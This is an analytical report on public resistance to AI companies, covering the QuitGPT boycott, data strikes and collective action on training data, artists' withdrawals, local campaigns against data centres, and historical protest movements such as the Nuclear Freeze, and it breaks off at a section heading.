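QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of an AI company, also began with an injustice. Public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fund. Activists launched the campaign in January 2026, and it soon had more than 17,000 pledges to cancel, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. Its trigger event came at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US Department of War just after Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models.

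The campaign's totals then rose quickly. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reported a claim of 1.5 million people, and Fox 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported one of 2.5 million. By June the figure was four million, according to Caswell's (2026) *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. These totals cover more than cancellations. Fox 13 explained that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or merely shared news of the boycott, so it could include people who had never paid OpenAI.

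Independent measurements confirm that customers reacted, but on a smaller scale. The research firm Sensor Tower found that US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of 9%, according to Futurism. Downloads fell by 13%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and if few people delete it on a normal day, four times as many may still be few. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* put the app's daily users at 250.5 million worldwide despite the protest. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February and about 1.2 billion by December.

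Many of those who left went to Anthropic's Claude. It became the most popular app in Apple's US store that weekend, as Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and its US downloads passed ChatGPT's for the first time. The boycott was only one cause. Fortune (2026) noted that Claude had ranked 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and had been in the top ten ever since. In March OpenAI still had about five times as many paid US accounts as Anthropic, according to card data in Frommer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (2026).

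One change in conduct matches QuitGPT's demand to "Stop Buying Elections", which appears on a copy of the campaign's website. Brockman and his wife had also promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a fund that opposes candidates who favour stricter AI rules. At the end of September 2026 the New York Times reported that Brockman would not fulfil the promise, after what Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, calls intense backlash. The boycott probably contributed to that backlash, but seven months had passed since the wave of cancellations, and by then the fund had many other critics. The fund had already spent tens of millions of dollars.

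### What a cancellation costs OpenAI

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, and it planned to raise no more than $20 billion in new capital, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The average paying US customer spent $22 in March, according to Frommer's data, or $264 a year at that rate.

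Faisal's figures imply that about one in 12 weekly users pays. If all of QuitGPT's four million people left ChatGPT for a year, and one in 12 had been paying, OpenAI would lose about 333,000 subscribers. The table compares that case with two larger ones.

| Subscribers who leave for a year | Revenue lost | Share of annual revenue | Share of new capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333,000 | $88 million | 0.2% | 0.4% |
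| 4 million | $1.06 billion | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 million | $2.64 billion | 5.3% | 13.2% |

About 19 million subscribers would have to leave to cut OpenAI's revenue by a tenth. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, so it was spending about $21 billion a quarter. The loss of $88 million equals roughly nine hours of that spending. OpenAI already spends twice what it earns and investors cover the difference, so it can survive a boycott that would hurt a supermarket.

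Even these figures overstate the boycott's effect, because many subscribers leave anyway. An October 2026 study of card payments by Mark Egan and colleagues found that the four largest providers keep only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year (reported in Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). If boycotters would otherwise have cancelled at that rate, the campaign cost OpenAI only about 50% to 70% of the sums in the table. But a company that loses most of its subscribers every year depends heavily on new ones, so a campaign could do more damage by putting people off joining than through the cancellations it counted.

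The boycott could also have worked through investors, who might have forced a change of course if they had taken the cancellations as a sign of lasting decline. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and a 1% fall would be $12.5 billion, far more than any plausible loss of subscriptions. But OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the quarter after the boycott and by almost 50% in the next. Dina reports that new models, price cuts and demand for AI agents drove the recovery.

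### Changing supplier or doing without

The historian Rutger Bregman argued for the boycott in The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, saying that great boycotts succeed when it is easy to buy a different brand. Easy switching helps a boycott gather supporters, but it also limits what they can achieve, since a person who moves from ChatGPT to Claude still pays for frontier AI. Lisa reports that consumers see the main chatbots as close substitutes and are much less loyal to any provider than to AI itself.

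Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion. Most of that growth was probably unrelated to QuitGPT, but any money the boycott moved went to another frontier AI company. A study of seven AI assistants between 2023 and 2025, summarized by the University of Maryland's Smith School, found that major launches tended to expand the whole market, with little sign that the leading products took users from one another. If so, a publicized contest between two chatbots may even attract people who had used neither.

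Switching can still influence how companies behave. If Anthropic gains customers by turning down a contract, and OpenAI loses some by accepting it, both have a reason to think differently about the next contract. That could amount to a condition on use, though only where the competing company behaves better. A reply to *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic also allows military uses of its models. Switching also can't hold back anything that all the companies do, such as building more capable models, because customers who object have no competitor to switch to and can only stop using AI products.

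Most people would lose little by giving up AI entirely. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, estimated how much money US adults would want in return for giving up chatbots for a month. The median was $11.40 in March 2026, up from $3.40 the previous July. The March mean was $124.50, because some people value chatbots far more than the rest do. Organizers of a full boycott could therefore easily recruit many users, but probably few subscribers, who presumably value chatbots most. A boycott is also getting harder to organize, since the median more than tripled in eight months.

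### Data strikes

In a data strike, a group of people withhold or delete the data that a company uses to train its systems. A company loses customers in an ordinary boycott, but a data strike can also make the product worse for everyone who stays.

Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated users withholding their data from a recommendation system in *"Data Strikes"* (2019). They removed a chosen share of users from a large public collection of film ratings, retrained the system on the rest and measured how much worse its suggestions became. They also simulated strikes by similar users, such as fans of one kind of film, because a recommender learns a person's taste from similar people. Small strikes had little effect. A strike by 30% of users could halve the system's accuracy, according to a 2021 summary by Karen Hao in MIT Technology Review.

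Strikers can also give their data to a competitor, which again weakens one company and strengthens another. In a later simulation, Vincent and Hecht (2021) found that a small competitor could in some cases get 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance if 20% of users gave it their data. People who moved from ChatGPT to Claude may have done something similar by accident, if they let Anthropic train on their conversations.

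Film recommendations are a favourable case for strikers because the service depends on ratings from its own users and needs fresh ones as new films appear. A language model, by contrast, learns from trillions of words from across the web, many of them copied in several places. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Dongyang Fan and colleagues compared fairly small language models trained with and without the websites that had opted out of AI companies' data collection. Leaving those sites out barely reduced the models' general knowledge. The models did lose knowledge in specialist fields such as biomedicine when the researchers left out the major publishers.

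A medical publisher has an advantage like the retailer's, because an AI company can't easily find a substitute for its journals if it withdraws them. When a million people withdraw their forum posts, similar writing by millions of others remains.

### How a small group can steer an algorithm

People who can't deprive a system of data may still be able to change what it learns. Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic worked out when this is possible in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). In their model, a company trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on data from a whole population. Members of a collective add an agreed signal to each item of their own data and attach the label they want the classifier to associate with that signal. Freelancers on a job platform, for example, might want its software to connect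 a certain marker in a CV with a certain skill.

For this strategy, they proved a minimum level of success:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · Δ · ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the collective's share of the population whose data the company trains on.
- S(α) is the collective's success, meaning the probability that the trained classifier gives the wanted label to an item from the population once it carries the signal.
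- ξ (xi) is an upper limit on the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal, so a rare signal has a small ξ.
- Δ (delta) measures how strongly ordinary data contradicts the collective. It is the largest gap, among items with the signal, between the probability of the most likely label and the probability of the label the collective wants.
- ε (epsilon) measures how far the company's classifier falls short of the best possible one. It is zero for a perfect learner.

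If the learner is perfect (ε = 0), the contradiction is as large as possible (Δ = 1) and the signal appears in one in 1,000 ordinary items (ξ = 0.001), a collective with 1% of the data is guaranteed a success rate of at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90%. With 0.5% of the data, the guaranteed rate is about 80%. With 0.1%, it is close to zero, because the collective's items are then no more common than the ordinary items that contradict them. Hardt and colleagues also ran more than 2,000 training runs on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelance platform, and the results closely matched the theory.

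A collective of 1% can succeed even though a data strike of 1% would have no noticeable effect, because its members use a signal that almost nobody else's data contains. The collective gains control over how the system treats items that carry the signal. That may help freelancers get fairer treatment, but it doesn't stop the platform from using the classifier or make the classifier worse at anything else. The tactic also works only if the company keeps training on the members' data and doesn't filter out the signal.

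Later studies found further obstacles. Aditya Karan and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), had two groups with different aims act on the same system. The first group's effectiveness fell by as much as 75% when the second joined in, even though neither was trying to obstruct the other. Rushabh Solanki and colleagues, in *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), examined companies that train with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data can have much influence. The noise also makes collective action harder, so a company could weaken a collective while improving everyone's privacy.

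Some groups go further and publish material that they hope will corrupt AI training. These efforts attract attention, but developers can filter the data they collect, and any corrupting material that gets through could harm people who rely on the system and had no part in the dispute.

### Artists who withdraw their work

Artists have tried most of these methods. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. Eight never used generative AI, six used it rarely and one used it sometimes. The researchers describe this non-use as collective resistance that takes continual work, and they place it alongside other tactics. Fan-fiction writers have taken down public stories, in effect a data strike, and moderators of online art communities have restricted AI-made images. The moderators' rules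 are perhaps the art world's closest equivalent to the shared rules of a refusal community, because they bind everyone who takes part.

Withdrawal comes too late for work that companies have already copied. LAION-5B, a public index of images used to train several image generators, listed 5.85 billion captioned pictures when it appeared in 2022. By the spring of 2023, the start-up Spawning had collected requests to keep 80 million works out of the next version of one of those generators, Stable Diffusion. That number equals about 1.4% of the pictures in LAION-5B. An artist who leaves the web now protects only future drawings, and loses the audience that would have found them there.

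A company that hosts people's work may also stop them from withdrawing it. In 2024 some contributors to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, deleted or altered their answers after the site agreed to supply content to OpenAI. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of the contributors. In the same year Reddit reportedly licensed its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year. In both cases the company controlled and sold access to material that its users had written.

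Licensing can give creators more than withdrawal does if they negotiate together, as the screenwriters have tried to do. A licence brings in money and can carry conditions, while an artist who withdraws gets nothing from the company and hardly slows it down. But a licence also supplies what refusers wanted to withhold. Artists who oppose image generators on principle, or who fear losing commissions to them, don't get what they want by selling the training material. Licences also weaken everyone else's refusal, since a company that has licensed one large picture library has less need of the next.

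Developers also have machine-made data. Microsoft built much of the training material for its Phi-4 model (2024) from text that other models had written. Some artists hope this will eventually ruin the systems, because models trained repeatedly on their own output deteriorate, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this deterioration doesn't occur when developers add synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing the human data with it. Companies still hold that original data, including the work of artists who have since withdrawn.

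AI companies can't generate new knowledge, such as this week's news or the results of a new medical trial, or find it in data they copied earlier. Those who hold this material have the strongest position in any data strike and are few enough to organize, but many have preferred to sell. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, gave Microsoft access to its articles for an initial fee of $10 million. Some of the academics who wrote the articles complained that nobody had asked them.

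## Refusal by the places asked to host a technology

AI companies can receive training data over a network, but the computers that process it must be housed in buildings that need land, electricity, cooling and permits. People who live near a proposed site can therefore refuse something the company needs, even if they never use AI and have written nothing useful for training it.

An American company with the president's support may still need a county board to rezone a field, a utility to supply power, a water authority to supply water and a regulator to license its backup generators. The project needs all four approvals, so opponents can stop it by securing one refusal. If each approval has an independent 90% chance, the chance of getting all four is 0.9⁴, or 66%. A campaign that lowers each chance to 70% lowers the chance of getting all four to 24%.

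But a developer can apply in several places at once. If it applies at ten sites and has a 24% chance at each, the probability that at least one application succeeds is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. Local refusal is therefore much less effective against a project that can move than against one tied to a single place. The calculation assumes that places decide independently, so it fails if a refusal in one county makes others more likely, or if a state or national government joins the refusal.

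### Nuclear power in Austria and Germany

Austria had already built its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky let voters decide whether to switch it on. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted no, a majority of fewer than 30,000 out of about 3.2 million votes. Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some people probably voted no to oppose him rather than the reactor. He stayed in office, and parliament banned nuclear power stations the following month.

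The vote was national, and opposition was strongest at the other end of the country from the reactor, in Vorarlberg, where 84% voted no. The vote stopped the reactor but did not reduce demand for electricity. The owners built a coal-fired station at nearby Dürnrohr instead, and Austria still imports power from neighbours that run reactors.

Germany's refusal began locally and took much longer. In February 1975 farmers and winegrowers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, on the Rhine, partly because they feared mist from the cooling towers would harm their vines. Police removed them, but about 28,000 people returned within days, and some stayed for months. The utility never built the reactor. Similar tactics failed at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, where the reactor opened in 1986 even though about 100,000 people had demonstrated against it in 1981.

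The movement lasted because it became a political party. The Greens entered the national parliament in 1983 and the government in 1998, and in 2002 that government limited reactors to an average life of about 32 years. Angela Merkel's government extended the limit in 2010, but the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 led her government to reverse this decision. Later that month the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, and in June parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. An energy crisis postponed the last three closures to April 2023, 48 years after the occupation.

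Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the German phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. The estimate is an informed guess based on a few hours' research into each case. Protest plausibly mattered less than in the GM food dispute, because an accident on the scale of Fukushima would have frightened politicians anyway. But the accident didn't lead France to close its reactors, and France had no comparable party in a position to demand it.

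The phase-out also did harm. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to estimate what each would have produced if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, and put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier draft of the paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

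Defenders of the phase-out reply that coal-fired generation in Germany roughly halved between 2010 and 2023, even as the reactors closed. They also argue that it encouraged investment in wind and solar power, which might have grown more slowly if reactors had kept their share of the market. The economists' comparison takes the growth of renewables as given, so it can't test this argument. But coal use would have fallen faster if Germany had built the same wind and solar farms and kept its reactors. There is good evidence of harm in the first years, but the long-term balance depends on how much renewable power Germany would have built without the phase-out. Either way, people downwind of coal plants bore much of the harm from closures that people near the reactors had wanted.

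### Nuclear tests in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union began testing nuclear weapons in 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from underground tests there. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov read an appeal on television instead of the poems viewers expected, and a mass movement formed within days. It took the name Nevada-Semipalatinsk to show solidarity with Americans protesting at the Nevada test site.

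Harrison reports that the movement forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The other seven went ahead, three of them before the movement existed. The last took place in October 1989, and Nursultan Nazarbayev, the president of Kazakhstan, closed the site in August 1991.

The military had another test site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but carried out only one more test there, in October 1990. The protesters were lucky in their timing. A decade earlier, the police would probably have arrested the organizers. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had already suspended testing once, from 1985 to 1987, and the Soviet Union collapsed before its generals could move the programme.

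### A balloon flight over Sweden

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), a Harvard University project, aimed to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The researchers planned to test their balloon in June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. This first flight would have released no particles.

On 24 February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to demand that Harvard cancel a test flight in Sweden for its solar geoengineering experiment. They objected that nobody had consulted them, that the technology carried catastrophic risks, and that it would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. On 31 March Harvard's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden.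 In March 2024 Harvard announced that the lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, was no longer pursuing the experiment. Harrison dates the letter to February 2022, which can't be right because the committee had already responded by then.

Harrison estimates that the letter raised the probability of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points. The flight didn't threaten anyone's water or electricity bill, so Harvard couldn't have satisfied its opponents with money or better equipment. They used a local site to refuse a technology in principle, and they succeeded partly because a university cares about its reputation and Harvard had little to gain from one balloon. Companies have been harder to stop. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released small amounts of reflective particles over Mexico in 2022, and another company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles.

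### How many data centres opponents have stopped

Most published totals for data centres come from three organizations, which count different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, combines projects that opponents blocked with those they only delayed. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years. The combined figure for 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of this year, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the total for the second quarter.

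The climate news outlet Heatmap counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition, and its *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports the results. The third organization, the climate company Relae (formerly Carbon Direct), counts projects that community opposition stopped. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) summarizes its count.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | What counts | Projects | Value |
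|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January to September | Cancelled | Not stated | $260 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Cancelled | Not stated | $130 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July to September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

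Heatmap's total for the same three months is twice Relae's. Heatmap considers its figure too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. However, opposition may not explain every cancellation. Local governments rejected seven of the 16 projects Relae counted and stopped four more with zoning bans, but developers withdrew the other five.

The trend is clearer than the totals. Relae counted only seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). Active opposition groups grew in number from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and are now active in 49 states. Demonstrators gathered in Imperial, California, in July, and in New York City and Kenilworth, New Jersey, in October.

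Tribal governments have also opposed data centres. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation in western New York has gone to court over one planned next to its territory. A tribe can keep a developer off land it governs, but it has no vote on what is built across the boundary, even if noise and generator exhaust reach its members.

### Moratoria and the November 2026 ballot

A moratorium is a temporary halt on permits, usually to give officials time to write rules. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) found that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Many governments now act before anyone has proposed a project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

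On 14 July, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium, a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts of these data centres to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters. But New York had not attracted the largest data centres, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), and developers often ask for more connections than they intend to use.

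Maine's legislature had approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. The dispute complicates the idea of refusal by a host community, because the residents who would have lived beside the data centre were not the ones trying to stop it, and the moratorium would have overruled them.

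Texas matters far more to the industry. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development", but *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes how he reversed course. In June 2026 he ordered regulators to make data centres pay the full cost of their electrical infrastructure. In August he paused new grid connections, and in September he paused environmental permits until the state had audited the planned projects. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the August order could delay about 300 large data centres but leaves out many others. In September Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) named Arizona, Kansas, New Hampshire, Ohio and Oklahoma as states that might follow.

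Voters went further than most governors in restricting data centres. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted at least 50 local measures on data centres in 13 states during 2026. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 of them by 4 November and chosen tighter control in 46. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) covers only the 3 November measures, in ten states, and reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development. The industry's only victory that day was in Harwood, North Dakota, where the developer Applied Digital had begun building a data centre in 2025.

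These results are overwhelming, but they don't come from a random sample of towns. Citizens put more than half of the November measures on the ballot, and people rarely gather signatures unless there is already anger in their town. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the campaign group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten Ohio cities and villages and won all ten, several with more than 70% of the vote. Some of those places had no project to reject. Still, the votes were binding in many towns, and a charter amendment is harder to undo than a council's moratorium because voters usually have to approve the change.

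### How much computing power refusal removes

Bans have stopped much less construction than their number suggests. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the bans were holding up projects with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. This fits Data Center Watch's finding that many places restrict data centres before any developer has shown interest. Rejections and withdrawals of particular projects account for most of the lost investment.

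That investment is hard to convert into computing power because announcements differ in which costs they include. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion with its chips, and perhaps $12 billion for the building and electrical equipment alone. Heatmap's $260 billion could therefore represent anything from about 5 to 22 gigawatts. The table below shows how long developers would need to replace the lost capacity if they built at a steady 38 gigawatts a year.

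| Capacity stopped | If no project moves | If half moves | If nine-tenths moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 GW (local bans only) | 22 days | 11 days | 2 days |
| 5.2 GW ($260 billion, chips included) | 50 days | 25 days | 5 days |
| 21.7 GW ($260 billion, chips excluded) | 208 days | 104 days | 21 days |

The bottom-left figure, about seven months, would be a serious delay. It is also the least likely, because it assumes that every cancelled project was real, that none included chips in its stated cost, and that nobody built a replacement. Developers regularly propose more sites than they need. Many data centres also serve ordinary cloud storage or everyday chatbot use, so losing capacity would not necessarily delay the training of a new frontier model by the same amount.

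Data center construction has continued to grow. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* lists 3,146 US projects, worth about $3 trillion, that are due to begin construction between 2026 and 2030. In October 2026 the same firm reported in *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* that construction starts were still rising sharply despite the cancellations. Projects run late for many reasons, including transformer shortages and long waits for grid connections. Patrizio (2026) warned in July, in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could be late. A campaign that seems to have caused a delay may therefore only have lengthened one that had other causes.

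The opposition could still become a serious constraint. About $1 trillion of planned investment now faces sustained or meaningful local resistance, according to Heatmap, and about half of the projects that met such resistance in 2026 were cancelled. If that rate held and the money didn't go elsewhere, about $500 billion of investment would be lost, a sixth of the five-year total that Industrial Info Resources tracks.

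### Where the projects go

Some cancelled projects reappear elsewhere, though the totals for cancellations don't show how many. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and a few months later won approval for a large expansion in neighbouring Mount Pleasant. In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged Elon Musk's company xAI over pollution from its data centre. xAI installed many of the gas turbines for a second data centre just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Opposition may not have caused the move in either case, since both companies wanted to expand in the area anyway.

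The best evidence that developers move to another country when refused comes from Asia, where the refusal came from a government. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and partly lifted the ban in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of capacity in 2021 and more than 1,300 by 2024, counting planned sites. In 2025 Johor also stopped approving the types of data centre that used the most water.

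Data centres can move more easily than power stations because a chatbot's answer can be sent cheaply over any distance. New Yorkers can use a model that runs in Ohio and barely notice the difference. Residents who refuse a data centre therefore lose little beyond the taxes and jobs they might have gained.

A developer that moves loses time and must often accept a site with a weaker grid or less water. A state such as Texas is hard to replace because so many projects have already gone there. American companies can also build abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are doing in Abu Dhabi, though they need permission to export advanced chips. Refusal by scattered counties mostly changes where developers build, but simultaneous pauses in several of the largest states could slow the whole industry.

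### What remains once the developer pays

Most stated objections to data centres concern the facilities rather than AI. Data Center Watch's first report listed utility bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, gave much the same reasons for the state's moratorium. Verasight's July 2026 poll found that most Americans use AI but oppose building more data centres, which suggests that most opponents are not refusing the technology.

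Developers can meet many of these objections with money or engineering. After a Chilean court partly revoked Google's permit for a data centre near Santiago in 2024, the company said it would start again with air cooling, which uses far less water. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a project that would have relied on city water. The developer switched to air cooling and continued the project on the same site, which is outside the city limits. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and to stop asking for local property-tax breaks.

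Such promises are affordable. If meeting every complaint about bills, water and noise cost $1 billion per gigawatt, the total cost of an AI data centre would rise by only about 2%. These payments would benefit residents, and in this report's terms they count as a condition on use. They would not make the models safer, and might make it easier to build more data centres.

Yet opposition grew after Microsoft's promise and after Texas ordered data centres to pay their way. Residents may not believe the companies, or may have already seen their bills rise. "When they make infrastructure improvements, who does that cost go to?" Lorraine McAvoy, a resident, asked in a comment that Fortune quoted. Relae found that secrecy around projects also turns communities against them. Other objections are harder to settle with money. According to Mahoney, Black environmental organizers want a meaningful say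 in whether a polluting facility comes to their neighbourhood at all. Some farmers would rather keep a valley as it is than accept any payment.

Some opponents object to AI itself, but their number is hard to measure. The ballot measures covered zoning, electrical capacity and particular sites, not whether anyone should build more powerful models. Zoning boards have authority over land, so a resident who mainly worries about losing a job to AI, or about humans losing control of it, has good reason to talk about water instead. The stated objections probably understate hostility to AI. A vote on a quiet, air-cooled data centre with a binding contract to cover its neighbours' electricity costs would give a better measure.

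## Turning refusal into votes, laws and demands for AI safety

A town's voters can keep a data centre off its land, but they can't decide what a company trains in its existing data centres. Rules about which AI models a company may build or release have to come from a legislature or a treaty, so people who want such rules need politicians' votes. Politicians ignore most of the opinions that voters give to pollsters, but they listen to a constituency, meaning a group whose votes they think they could win or lose.

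### How a minority becomes a constituency

A minority needs a shared demand that fits on a petition and that a lawmaker could turn into a bill. One such demand is that no new model go on sale until an outside laboratory has tested it, which is more specific than a warning that AI is dangerous. The minority also needs an organization with members it can call on before every vote, because politicians can wait out one angry meeting. Allies in office write the bill and negotiate for it, and experts help them answer critics who call it naive.

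Salience, the weight an issue carries when people choose a candidate, is often harder to get than agreement. Suppose 64,000 of a district's 100,000 voters think AI is developing too fast, but only 1% of them, or 640, would change their vote over it. Another 3,000 voters care so much about some other cause that half of them, or 1,500, would switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the small group can change the margin by 3,000 votes and the large one by only 1,280.

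### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote a short *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A complete halt was easier for voters to understand than the ceilings set by earlier arms-control treaties, and Forsberg argued that it would also be easier to check, since any new missile would break it.

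Organizers put the nuclear freeze to voters before they took it to Washington. In November 1980 it won 59% of the vote in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, and it carried most of the towns there that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day. About 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982. That June as many as a million people demonstrated in New York's Central Park. By the end of the year the campaign's petitions had several million signatures, and freeze referendums had passed in nine states and failed only in Arizona.

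Groups of doctors and scientists gave the movement expert backing. In May 1983 the American Catholic bishops published a pastoral letter that supported a verifiable halt, which made it harder to dismiss the movement as left-wing. Edward Markey, a young representative from Massachusetts, introduced the freeze resolution in the House, where it lost by two votes in August 1982. Democrats gained 26 seats in that November's midterms, and the House passed the resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983.

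But the resolution was not binding. Within three weeks the same House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have forbidden, and in October the Senate rejected the freeze. Some members had evidently used the resolution to please the movement without giving it what it asked for. Neither superpower ever froze its arsenal on the movement's terms.

Reagan's language did change, though not steadily. In a radio address in April 1982 he told the protesters, "I'm with you", but that October he suggested that the Soviets had manipulated them. Harrison reverses the order of these statements. The lasting change came afterwards. In 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might visit the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. In January 1984 he gave a televised speech calling for dialogue, in which he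 imagined an ordinary Soviet couple meeting an American one.

Two treaties followed. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles. In 1991 George H. W. Bush signed the START treaty, which cut long-range arsenals.

Historians disagree about how much of this the movement caused. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons much of the credit. Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that public pressure pushed the administration into arms talks sooner than it wanted. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), puts more weight on Reagan's own fright in late 1983, after a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow. Paul Lettow (2005) traces Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons to long before the freeze.

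Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points and the probability of the treaties by 5 to 15. All of Harrison's figures are rough guesses, but a smaller effect on the treaties makes sense. Reagan could change his tone alone, but the treaties needed Soviet agreement, and most accounts give Gorbachev a larger part in them than any protester.

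The nuclear freeze movement failed its biggest electoral test. Polls usually found that more than 70% of Americans supported a freeze. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, endorsed it, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

### What Americans think of AI

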